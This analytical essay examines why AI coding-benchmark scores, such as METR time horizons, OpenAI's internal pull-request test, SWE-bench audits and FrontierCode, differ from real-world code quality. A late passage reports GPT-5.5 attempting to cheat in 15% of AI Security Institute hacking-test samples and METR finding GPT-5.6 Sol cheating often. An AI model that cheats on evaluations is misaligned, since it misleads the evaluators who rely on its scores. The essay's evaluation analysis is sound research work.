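Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of tasks the model can do, not how long it can run.

METR measured a 50% horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and an 80% horizon of 20 minutes, according to figures that tdo (2025) posted in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. Those two numbers are enough to recover the slope. σ(x) equals 0.8 when x is ln 4, or 1.39, so β must be 1.39 / ln(92/20), which is about 0.91. The curve then predicts:

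- for a one-hour task, σ(0.91 × ln(92/60)) = σ(0.39), or about 60%
- for an eight-hour task, σ(0.91 × ln(92/480)) = σ(−1.50), or about 18%

If o3 had a 60% chance of solving each interview problem, it would have solved about 11 of the 18. Its chance of solving at least 17 would have been roughly 0.1% if the problems were independent. Its actual score was near-perfect, so the interview problems were much easier for o3 than their length suggests.

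The length explanation probably fails even allowing for errors in the measurements. A revised version of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) puts o3's horizon at 110 minutes and reports that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. With a ratio of five, the predicted success rates become 63% and 22%.

The curve may also have the wrong shape. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, whereas METR's formula assumes a steady rise. But one hour lies between o3's 80% and 50% horizons, so any curve that falls with task length and passes through both points must predict a success rate between 50% and 80% for a one-hour task.

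The human times could also be wrong. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If o3's horizon were 2.3 times longer, its predicted success rate on a one-hour task would still be only about 76%. METR estimated in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) that correcting for noise in the human times might instead shorten the 50% horizons of the most capable models by about 30%, though it could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

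o3's pull-request score is consistent with this curve. A 44% chance of success corresponds to a task of about two hours, and plenty of code changes take someone new to the code that long. Its 95% score on the interview is harder to explain, because that success rate corresponds to a task of under four minutes, and the interview problems were hour-long.

Models may do better on the interview than on METR's tasks because the interview has visible tests, depends less on tools and more closely resembles training data. Incomplete instructions in METR's tasks are a less likely explanation, because METR also designed its tasks to be self-contained and well specified. The interview's one-hour length may also overstate how long the work takes if it includes time that a candidate spends talking to the interviewer.

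Short coding problems aren't exceptionally easy for models in general. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR estimated horizons of 50 to 200 minutes for several kinds of intellectual work, including the short coding problems in LiveCodeBench. Even a model with a 200-minute horizon would have only a 75% chance of solving a one-hour problem if its success rate fell with problem length as steeply as o3's.

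Tasks of the same length can also differ greatly in difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of OpenAI's later model GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Length predicts average success reasonably well, but it predicts success on any particular task poorly.

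### Unfamiliar code

An employee who changes OpenAI's code already knows where things are in it. Interview problems don't require that knowledge, so a newcomer is at no disadvantage on them.

METR measured how much this knowledge helps, using real work from one of its private codebases. It took five recent issues, split one into two, and gave the six tasks to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. It also timed the staff who maintain the code and, on four of the tasks, outside contractors. Maintainers graded the solutions by hand as they would a colleague's pull request, from 0 for a change that needed a fundamental rewrite to 1 for one they could merge as it was.

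| METR's task | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | o1's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 0.88 |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 0.85 |
| Issue 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0 |
| Issue 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0 |

The contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, but the extra time was similar on every task, between 64 and 93 minutes. Not knowing the code seems to have added a roughly fixed amount of time, an hour or more, however small the change. Even with the extra time, their solutions to issues 8 and 11 did not get full marks.

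METR found that the models' results matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. With o1's horizon of 39 minutes and o3's slope, the formula predicts that o1 would succeed on these four tasks about 81% of the time based on the maintainers' times, and about 33% based on the contractors'. o1's average score was 0.43. Four tasks are very few, and the average includes partial credit, but the prediction from the maintainers' times is clearly too high.

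Issue 11 required almost no programming skill, only simple comments in ten Python files, yet the three models failed all 30 attempts. METR observed that the contractors often didn't know the tools and techniques in the codebase. The models knew them but seemed to struggle with the wider context of a real codebase.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much unfamiliar code lowered o3's success rate. If a change takes an employee an hour and a newcomer 80 minutes longer, the average gap in METR's four cases, o3's predicted success falls from 60% to 41%. With the same 80 minutes added, o3's 44% is about what the curve predicts for changes that take an employee 40 minutes. OpenAI's codebase may well be harder to learn than METR's, in which case the changes could have been even smaller.

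SWE-bench Verified, which uses public code, also shows the effect of having to learn an unfamiliar codebase. Annotators estimated how long each issue would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the codebase. METR gave contractors four issues that annotators expected to take under 15 minutes, and they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. On two issues estimated at one to four hours, the contractors took between two and three hours, so the estimates were more accurate for longer work. A fixed amount of time spent learning the code would produce this pattern, since it is a smaller share of a longer task.

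Understanding existing code is also a different skill from writing new code. Another test in OpenAI's April 2025 card, SWE-Lancer, uses real freelance jobs and counts the money a model would have earned. In one part the model writes the code, and in the other it chooses the best of several proposed fixes. o4-mini earned $56,375 for writing code but at most $14,250 for choosing fixes. o1 had earned $137,125 for choosing fixes. OpenAI found that o4-mini often misidentified the cause of the bug. It had nearly perfect scores on the interview coding problems, which contain no existing code to diagnose.

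### Hidden tests and many requirements

A model can use the results of visible tests to find and fix errors in its program, but when the tests are hidden, it has to determine whether the program is correct without them.

METR read through the attempts of the models it tested and found that all of them often had difficulty telling whether their solutions were correct when they had no unit tests or checking script. METR also sorted 32 of o1's failures by cause. In 16 of them, o1 had abandoned the task too early by submitting a nonsensical or unchecked answer, often before looking at all the code or information it needed. In an interview problem, a failed test would have exposed many of these answers immediately.

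The effect grows with the number of requirements a change has to meet, because missing one is enough to fail hidden tests. Suppose a pull request has 15 independent requirements, such as handling an empty file, leaving old settings working and updating every place that calls a function. If a model meets each one 95% of the time, it meets all 15 about 46% of the time (0.95^15).

Now suppose the same model can see the tests and uses them to find and fix nine out of ten of its misses. It then meets each requirement 99.5% of the time and all 15 about 93% of the time. The example is artificial, and real requirements are not independent, but it shows how a model could nearly always pass when it can see the tests and fail more than half the time when it can't, even if its first drafts are equally good.

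An interview problem probably also has fewer requirements, because a candidate must be able to finish it in an hour. If a problem has three requirements and the model has a 95% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all three 86% of the time, even without seeing the tests.

The published scores fit this account loosely. If completing a pull request were as hard as solving 2.4 SWE-bench tasks in a row, o3's 71% on SWE-bench would become 0.71^2.4, or 44%, on pull requests. The same exponent predicts 40% for deep research, 17% for o1 and 10% for GPT-4.5. The prediction for deep research is within the range that OpenAI's figures imply, and those for o1 and GPT-4.5 are slightly above their ranges. The exponent was chosen to match o3's scores, so only the other three models' scores can be used to test the idea. Poorer tool use in the weaker models could also produce this pattern.

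### Incomplete instructions

Vague instructions probably explain less of the difference than they would in everyday work. For each pull request, OpenAI had people write a prompt describing the required changes. SWE-bench issues were written for real projects rather than for a test, though the people who selected them removed the badly specified ones. If unclear instructions were the main problem, the pull requests might have been easier than the SWE-bench issues.

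The amount of guidance can still make a large difference. OpenAI varied it in a hacking exercise in the April 2025 card, where a model had to break into a simulated online retailer's network and find sensitive data. In 30 trials per condition, o3 and o4-mini never succeeded when given only the goal and a login key, or when also given a rough plan. Both succeeded fairly reliably when given part of the code for a solution. Partial code is a stronger form of help than a clear description, and hacking is not the same as editing a codebase, but the result is a reason to want to know what the human-written "hints" in the pull-request test contained.

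METR rated its longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as a scarce resource or an environment that changes while the model works. Each additional feature was associated with a success rate about 8% lower than the task's length predicted. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation in success that length left unexplained. METR only compared different tasks, so some other property of the messy ones could explain the lower success rates.

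The average METR task had 3.2 of the 16 features, and no task had more than eight. METR thought that writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. The pull-request test is much tidier than writing a paper, because it is graded automatically and nothing in its description suggests that anything other than the model changes the code. It may have only a few more of these features than an interview problem does.

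### Tools

o3-mini's calls to a tool that did not exist are enough to explain its zero. METR ran into the same kind of problem. It built different harnesses for o1-preview and o1 because they seemed to struggle with tools and with responding to the results of their actions.

METR attributed 12 of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4 to repeating an action that had already failed, compared with two of 32 failures by o1.

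By April 2025, difficulty using tools was a much weaker explanation for the best models' failures. METR reported that models at the time generally used the tools in its harness without trouble. Yet o3 still failed 56% of the pull requests.

### Likeness to training data

A model may do well on a problem because it was trained on the answer or on many similar problems. Either could raise scores on OpenAI's interview problems. Even if none leaked, a self-contained machine-learning exercise with a checkable answer probably resembles much of what models are trained on. OpenAI's internal codebase has much less in common with public code.

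METR tested whether models had done well because they had already seen the answers. It removed the public tasks from its suite, about 15% of the total, and 50% horizons stayed roughly the same for most models. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was 40% shorter because it had scored highly on a public set of machine-learning research tasks, though those scores seemed legitimate to METR. Memorised answers therefore don't seem to be the main reason for METR's results, but the test provides little evidence about OpenAI's 18 interview problems.

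Practice on similar problems is harder to detect because its effect remains when the public tasks are removed. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* raises this as an objection to METR's horizons. Only 14 of METR's tasks fall between one and four hours, and most of the task descriptions the post lists in that range are of hacking puzzles or machine-learning engineering. A developer could generate training problems of those types or pay a company to write them, and its model's horizon would rise without a comparable gain elsewhere. If that happened with o3, the one-hour prediction of 60% is too high for unfamiliar kinds of work, and o3's interview score would look even more exceptional.

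Scores on SWE-bench Verified may have been raised in the same way. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizons of 2024 models doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified and about every 143 days on METR's own tasks. If developers trained their models for SWE-bench Verified, a famous public benchmark, we would expect faster progress on it. The paper's explanation is instead that annotators underestimated how long the easiest issues take, which made the weaker models' horizons look too short.

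The results on METR's private issues are mild evidence that models don't do much worse on code just because it is private. No model could have seen the solutions, yet the contractors' times predicted the models' success fairly well without any adjustment for that. Where models do seem to do worse on private code, much of the gap may be due to unfamiliarity with the codebase.

### Time horizons in late 2026

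Later models have much longer time horizons than o3. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

If a model with a 16-hour horizon had o3's slope, it would succeed on about 93% of one-hour tasks and 65% of eight-hour tasks. Newer models may have a different slope, so these figures are rough. By this estimate, the model would do nearly as well on hour-long software tasks in general as o3 did on interview problems in April 2025.

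METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, found that progress was also getting harder to measure. METR had added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. METR had also added work that depends on judgement, which a program can't easily grade. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and they designed new tests of AI systems, none of which METR's staff considered useful.

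## What passing hidden tests says about a code change

OpenAI turned each employee's change into a set of hidden tests, so a computer can mark the pull-request test. In the invented example from earlier, the change stops a training program from restarting its learning rate after a crash. A model that fixes this fault properly would still fail if it called its new function `restore_step` and the hidden tests used `load_step`, the name the employee chose. Another model could fix the fault by pasting the same forty lines into three files without a comment and pass every test, though no colleague would approve the change.

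A model's score is too low when hidden tests reject correct changes and too high when they accept changes that nobody would merge. OpenAI keeps its tests private, so outsiders can't count either kind of error there. Since 2025, several groups have counted both kinds on public code.

### Correct changes that fail the tests

To build SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, and kept 500. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the problems.

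OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details of the code that a correct solution didn't need. In 26, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. The other seven had various other faults.

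One of the 49 asks for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a solution that does the same work under another name fails at the import, before any test runs. One of the 26 comes from a pull request that fixed three bugs in a mathematical function. The tests check all three fixes, but the description covers only one.

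The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 had trouble with. If the 362 problems outside the audit are all sound, 16% of the benchmark is faulty, which is still well above an earlier estimate of 5% to 10% by the research group Epoch AI. o3 scored 71% on SWE-bench Verified, so the faulty problems could account for as many as 16 of the 29 points it missed. Faulty problems therefore probably explain some of the drop between the interview problems and SWE-bench Verified.

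METR (2026) examined failed attempts instead of tests and found far fewer wrongful rejections. It asked maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, to review 31 AI-written changes that had failed the SWE-bench tests. The tests had rejected a valid change on only one of the 27 issues covered, though METR did not choose the sample at random. Both results can be right, because a test can be unfair to some correct solutions even though the attempts that actually failed it were wrong for other reasons. Counting faulty tests therefore overstates how many points a model loses to them, at least while the model still makes many real mistakes. As models improve and make fewer real mistakes, unfair tests cause a larger share of their failures.

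### Why OpenAI dropped two benchmarks

OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified because of contamination as well as faulty tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6 points on the benchmark. For one of them, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only` that the problem description doesn't mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it had memorized the parameter from the release notes of a later version of the software.

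OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Having seen the answer also helps a model pass unfair tests, because it knows the names that the tests require. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer one with longer tasks.

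OpenAI later retracted that recommendation after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. In its audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken.

By then the best models had reached 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, or about 587 tasks passed. Only 482 to 531 tasks are sound, depending on whose count is right, so at least 56 to 105 of those passes must come from broken tasks. Models may sometimes have guessed or remembered what a strict test required. But some tests were also so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. This was the fault the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the tasks, and the agents found it in 4.1%. OpenAI's earlier audit was unlikely to find weak tests because it examined problems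 that o3 often failed, and weak tests rarely produce failures.

### Passing changes that nobody would merge

Even thorough behavioural tests don't check much of what a reviewer looks at. METR measured this gap in August 2025 while trying to reconcile two of its own results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete about half of METR's hour-long tasks, but AI tools had slowed down experienced open-source developers in a trial where tasks often took about an hour.

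METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues from that trial, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib-js and three from the Python testing tool hypothesis. The maintainers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours for each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. The model worked in a simple harness and could not see the tests that the original developer had written. It passed them 38% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 points either way. METR's staff then read one attempt at each of 15 issues. They judged that the project could not merge any of these attempts without substantial extra work, including the four that had passed all the tests.

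| What the change lacked | Passed the tests | Failed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Correct core behaviour | 1 of 4 | 11 of 11 |
| Adequate tests of its own | 4 of 4 | 10 of 11 |
| Proper documentation | 3 of 4 | 8 of 9 |
| Correct formatting or type labels | 3 of 4 | 8 of 11 |
| Other aspects of code quality | 2 of 4 | 7 of 11 |

The changes that passed had much the same faults as those that failed, except in core behaviour. In one passing change, Claude wrote a function that cuts up text without splitting an emoji in half. It behaved exactly like the human version, but Claude had added needless checks and written its own code for something an existing library function already did. METR estimated that the passing changes would take 26 minutes each to repair, about a third of the time the maintainers needed to do the whole job.

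Four passing changes are too few to estimate how often passing changes are good enough to merge. If half were, a sample of four would contain no mergeable changes about 6% of the time. METR's own staff also judged the changes, and both projects have unusually high standards.

In METR's much larger 2026 study, four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 issues. Five models wrote the changes, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all five have since been replaced. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each change. METR told them to ignore missing tests, so they were more lenient on that point than they would be in practice.

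METR also mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Evidently, reviewers disagree or their standards change over the years. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%.

After this correction, acceptance rates were still 24 points below the test scores on average (standard error 2.7), compared with 35 points without it. About half of the changes that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. The maintainers rejected some for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others because they broke unrelated code or did not solve the problem. The human versions of these changes were small, altering about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in METR's first study.

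Test scores could also mislead about which models had improved. Claude Opus 4 had 60 changes that passed the tests, compared with 51 for its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then had 63 that passed, and most of its improvement was in code quality, which the tests don't measure.

### First drafts compared with finished work

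METR did not conclude that the models could not write code that a maintainer would accept. Each model submitted one attempt without feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises and resubmits a change after a reviewer comments on it. The human changes in the study had already been through their projects' reviews, so the maintainers were comparing the models' first attempts with finished work. METR thought that better prompts or harnesses would probably fix many of the problems in the models' code.

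This objection is reasonable, since a comment like "you forgot the documentation" is easy to act on. But better instructions don't fix everything. In the 2025 study, METR had told Claude to run any formatting checks the project provided, and three of the four passing changes still had faults in formatting or type labels. A reminder about style also wouldn't be enough to stop a model from breaking unrelated code.

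How much the objection matters depends on the purpose of the test. If OpenAI wants to know whether a model could do an engineer's work, a change that needs one round of comments is nearly a success. But OpenAI defines its High threshold by the effect of giving every researcher a capable engineering assistant. If each of the assistant's changes needs half an hour of repairs, it saves much less time than one would expect from its test score.

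METR also raised the possibility that AI systems may need less documentation and tidiness than people do, because they read quickly and remember a lot. It considered this somewhat unlikely, since large projects benefit from documentation and tidy code no matter who writes it.

### FrontierCode 2.0

In June 2026 Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, released FrontierCode, an attempt to build a reviewer's judgement into an automatic test. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects each spent more than 40 hours per task on it. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing FrontierCode* that the maintainers write a list of criteria for every task and mark some as blockers, which a change must meet before they would merge it. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Any other change scores the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

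Several of the checks address the errors that OpenAI and METR found. When a correct solution uses different names from the reference solution, a language model adapts the tests to fit, which can prevent import errors like the one in the `get_annotation` case. The grader also runs the model's own tests on the old, faulty code. They should fail there, because a test that passes hasn't detected the bug. The grader then checks for edits to files that the task didn't require changing. A language model judges style and design against the maintainer's written criteria.

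In one task, the model has to send every warning in a program through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 did this for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was identical, so the code would have passed a test of behaviour. The maintainer had made this grounds for blocking the change because a later change to the new function would affect only the first line.

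These judgements could be wrong too. Cognition had task writers try to pass with bad solutions and fail with good ones, and claimed 81% fewer errors than rival benchmarks. It is unclear what the 81% measures, because Lu and colleagues describe it in one place as a reduction in bad solutions accepted compared with SWE-bench Pro, and in another as a reduction in both kinds of error compared with several benchmarks.

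In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) made the tasks larger and the criteria stricter. The reference solutions change 89% more lines than those of version 1.1, and the tasks have 43% more blockers. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness. If the prompt describes a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a parallel piece of code, the model should find and fix both.

| Model | Score on 2.0 | Points lost since 1.1 | Score on 1.1 |
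|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 9.1 | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 10.5 | 53.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 19.0 | 47.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 21.2 | 47.5% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 22.7 | 47.0% |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 26.1 | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 24.6 | 43.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 26.5 | 44.2% |

In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in the company's comparison. A change that maintainers would merge can still lose marks for style, so the share of changes that clear every blocker must be at least 49.1%.

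On version 1.1, fewer than 11 points separated the eight models. The stricter version lowered the top two models' scores by about 10 points each and the others' by between 19 and 27, so models with similar scores on version 1.1 turned out to differ considerably in thoroughness. Cognition has a commercial interest in these results because it makes SWE-2, but it ranked SWE-2 only sixth on the new version. An independent tester also runs an adapted version with 132 tasks, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*.

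FrontierCode can't show how much of a model's drop in score is due to code quality alone, because its tasks are also harder than those in older benchmarks. Senior SWE-Bench, from the data company Snorkel, reports results on the same tasks with and without a judgement of design and taste. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, July 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 solved 56.8% of the tasks by the basic standard and 15.9% by the stricter one, while Claude Fable 5 solved 46.5% and 29.1%. GPT-5.5 led clearly by the basic standard but came last of the four models listed by the stricter one. METR had likewise found GPT-5 much weaker than Anthropic's models on code quality. The share of test-passing work that is mergeable therefore differs between models, and it may be unusually low for OpenAI's.

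### OpenAI's private tests

o3 reproduced 44% of the changes in the pull-request test. To estimate how many of its changes a reviewer would have accepted, let S be the score, q the share of passing changes that are good enough to merge, and r the share of failing changes that are good enough but fall foul of an unfair test. Then

acceptable share = S × q + (1 − S) × r

METR's results suggest that about half of passing changes (q) and about 1 in 27 failing changes (r) are acceptable. That would make the overall acceptable share 0.44 × 0.5 + 0.56 × 0.037, or about 24%. If every passing change and a fifth of the failing ones were acceptable, the share would be 55%. METR's values come from other models and from public projects, so the 24% illustrates how far the score could be from the true share and is not an estimate of o3's ability.

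OpenAI's pull-request test may be fairer than SWE-bench Verified in one respect. OpenAI traced many of the faults in public benchmarks to tests that developers had written to check one particular change, without considering other solutions. People wrote the prompts and hidden tests specially for the pull-request test, so they could have mentioned any name the tests required. If they overlooked one, though, the model had little chance of guessing it. GPT-5.2 could remember `edit_only` from public release notes, but OpenAI's internal code has no such notes.

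It is harder to rule out changes that pass the tests but aren't good enough to merge. OpenAI counted only the hidden tests, so a change with duplicated code, no documentation and no tests of its own would get full credit if it passed them. Research code may not need as much polish as code in scikit-learn, especially if an engineer will throw it away after one experiment. But these tasks came from changes that employees had made to a shared codebase, where colleagues have to work with the code afterward.

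In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes a rule for public rankings that would also suit private ones: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Under this rule, the trail should include audit results, the hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner set of tasks. In its cards up to April 2025, OpenAI explained why it thought the pull-request answers had not leaked, and disclosed one grading fault with a rough estimate of its effect. It did not publish the other items.

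OpenAI could supply much of the missing information without revealing any code. Its engineers could review 50 passing and 50 failing changes without knowing which were which, and the company could publish how many of each they would merge. The standard error of each merge rate would be at most about 7 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a rate of 24% from one of 55%.

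## How the pull-request scores rose until the test was retired

OpenAI kept using the pull-request test for about a year after o3 scored 44% on it in April 2025. The best score barely moved at first and then rose. OpenAI renamed the test early in 2026 and may have given it new tasks, then dropped it in July because it was becoming too easy.

| Card | Model | Name of the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
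| April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI PRs | 44% |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI PRs | no higher than GPT-5 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI PRs | 45% |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI PRs | 53% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | OpenAI PRs | same as GPT-5.2 Thinking |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Monorepo-Bench | slightly above the models compared |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Monorepo-Bench | slightly above the models compared |
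| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | – | OpenAI dropped the test |

### From 44% to 53% in 2025

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the highest score on the test for the reasoning version of GPT-5, one percentage point above o3. That lead is too small to count as progress, especially since the conditions may have changed. OpenAI ran GPT-5 at maximum verbosity, a setting that affects how much the model writes, and noted that changing it can affect scores.

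The harness may also have changed, and o3-mini's score of zero had shown how much the harness can affect results on this test. From August to December 2025, OpenAI wrote that "ChatGPT agent" edited the files, whichever model was being tested. This wording was new since o3's card, which predated ChatGPT agent's release in July. OpenAI may have started running every model in that product's harness, or it may have copied the text from the July card and never updated it.

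GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model built for long coding jobs, raised the best score to 53% in November. OpenAI described the model's improvement on the self-improvement tests as modest. The model can use compaction, which lets it keep working after it fills its context window (the amount of text it can handle at once). OpenAI credited compaction with some of the model's gains on long hacking tests but did not mention it for the pull-request test.

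The 8-point rise from GPT-5 is hard to judge because OpenAI still did not publish the number of tasks. If there were 200 tasks and the two scores were independent, the rise would be about 1.6 times its standard error, so the rise is probably real.

METR's time horizons suggest that this was an ordinary pace for the period. On METR's curve, o3's 44% corresponds to tasks that take a person about two hours. METR measured horizons of 2 hours 15 minutes for GPT-5 and 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If both models had o3's slope, the curve would predict:

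- for GPT-5, σ(0.91 × ln(135/120)), or about 53%
- for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, σ(0.91 × ln(162/120)), or about 57%

Their actual scores were 8 and 4 points lower. These differences mean little, because METR's 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's horizon ran from 65 minutes to four and a half hours, which corresponds to scores of 36% to 68%.

In December, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2-Codex had scored the same on the pull-request test as GPT-5.2 Thinking, the general-purpose model it was based on. The card's text gives no percentage for either model. From then on, OpenAI's text described results on the test only by comparison with other models.

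### Monorepo-Bench

The new name appeared between December 2025 and 5 March 2026, the date of OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). One other coding model released in that period, GPT-5.3-Codex, also did not reach the High threshold for self-improvement, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on 5 February.

Monorepo-Bench follows the same procedure as the old test, and OpenAI reused much of the wording. It uses a large internal monorepo, a single repository that holds the code for many projects.

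OpenAI described the old and new tasks differently, though. It had said that the old tasks came directly from internal pull requests and that models had to replicate its employees' contributions. It called the new tasks "pull-request style contributions", which could include tasks written for the test. It also changed the category from machine-learning research tasks to "software engineering/research-engineering tasks", which is broader and probably more accurate.

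OpenAI did not explain how the two tests are related. The broader description suggests that at least some of the tasks were new, though OpenAI may only have renamed the test, as a company might after moving its code into one repository. Neither the GPT-5.4 card nor the GPT-5.5 card gives the number of tasks.

The scores from before and after the change therefore can't be joined into one curve. Easier new tasks would raise scores even if the models had not improved, and harder ones would hide real progress. Running one model on both sets would show how much the difficulty changed. GPT-5.2 Thinking was probably run on both, because OpenAI used it as the main point of comparison for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but the text of the cards doesn't compare its two results.

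GPT-5.4 Thinking did slightly better on Monorepo-Bench than the models OpenAI compared it with. Seven weeks later, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 repeated the sentence reporting this result, with the new model's name in it. The repeated sentence seems to have been right, and *GPT 5.5*, thezvi's newsletter review of the card, also found little improvement on the test. There was still some reason to wonder whether anyone had checked the sentence, because one version of the card's section on self-improvement opens by saying that GPT-5.4 Thinking, the previous model, had not reached the High threshold. Readers also noticed a mix-up in the Monorepo-Bench chart, which OpenAI corrected.

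### Retirement in July 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, introduced new self-improvement tests with longer jobs, such as making a small model train faster. OpenAI wanted tests closer to the realistic, end-to-end work that newer models could attempt. It dropped Monorepo-Bench, which it said was "becoming saturated", and published no GPT-5.6 score on it.

The best models were probably passing most of the tasks. The two small gains in March and April are what one would expect near the top of a test. Scores could also have leveled off much lower, as they did near 80% on the multiple-choice interview questions, but OpenAI would then have had less reason to call the test saturated.

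The highest achievable score may also have been well below 100%. If 16% of the tasks had unfair hidden tests, roughly the share OpenAI's audit suggests for SWE-bench Verified, a model that made every change correctly could still score only about 84%.

As a rough outside check, METR's curve with o3's slope implies that a model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed on about 87% of tasks as hard as the ones o3 took in 2025, calculated as σ(0.91 × ln(960/120)). A score near the ceiling is therefore believable for the best models of mid-2026.

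Cheating could also have raised the scores. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that GPT-5.5 attempted to cheat in 15% of samples in the institute's hacking tests. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, cheating so often that METR did not consider the model's time-horizon result robust. OpenAI reported no cheating on Monorepo-Bench, whose hidden tests make the simplest kind of cheating difficult.

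With these reservations, the share of described changes to OpenAI's code that models could reproduce rose from under half in April 2025 to somewhere near the test's ceiling about fifteen months later. The task set may have changed during that time, so the size of the rise is uncertain. But the best models no longer show the gap between o3's near-perfect interview score and its 44% on real changes.

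### OpenAI-Proof Q&A

Scores stayed very low on another of OpenAI's internal tests, OpenAI-Proof Q&A (OPQA). It consists of 20 research or engineering problems that each delayed a major project at the company by at least a day. Some affected the outcome of large training runs and product launches. The test is called "OpenAI-Proof" because each problem took a team at OpenAI more than a day to solve.

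The model gets access to the code and to files saved from the original runs, and has to diagnose and explain the problem. It might have to find out why a system slowed down, why a measurement taken during training looked wrong, or where a subtle bug was.

In the pull-request version of the invented learning-rate example from earlier, the model is told that the learning rate must continue from where it stopped after a restart, and it has to make that happen. In an OPQA version, the model might be told only that a training run had turned out worse than expected. It would have to notice that the trouble began after a crash, rule out the other things that changed around that time, and trace the fault to the learning rate. Once an engineer knows the cause, the repair may take only a few minutes.

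| Model | OPQA score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 8% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8.33% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.7% |

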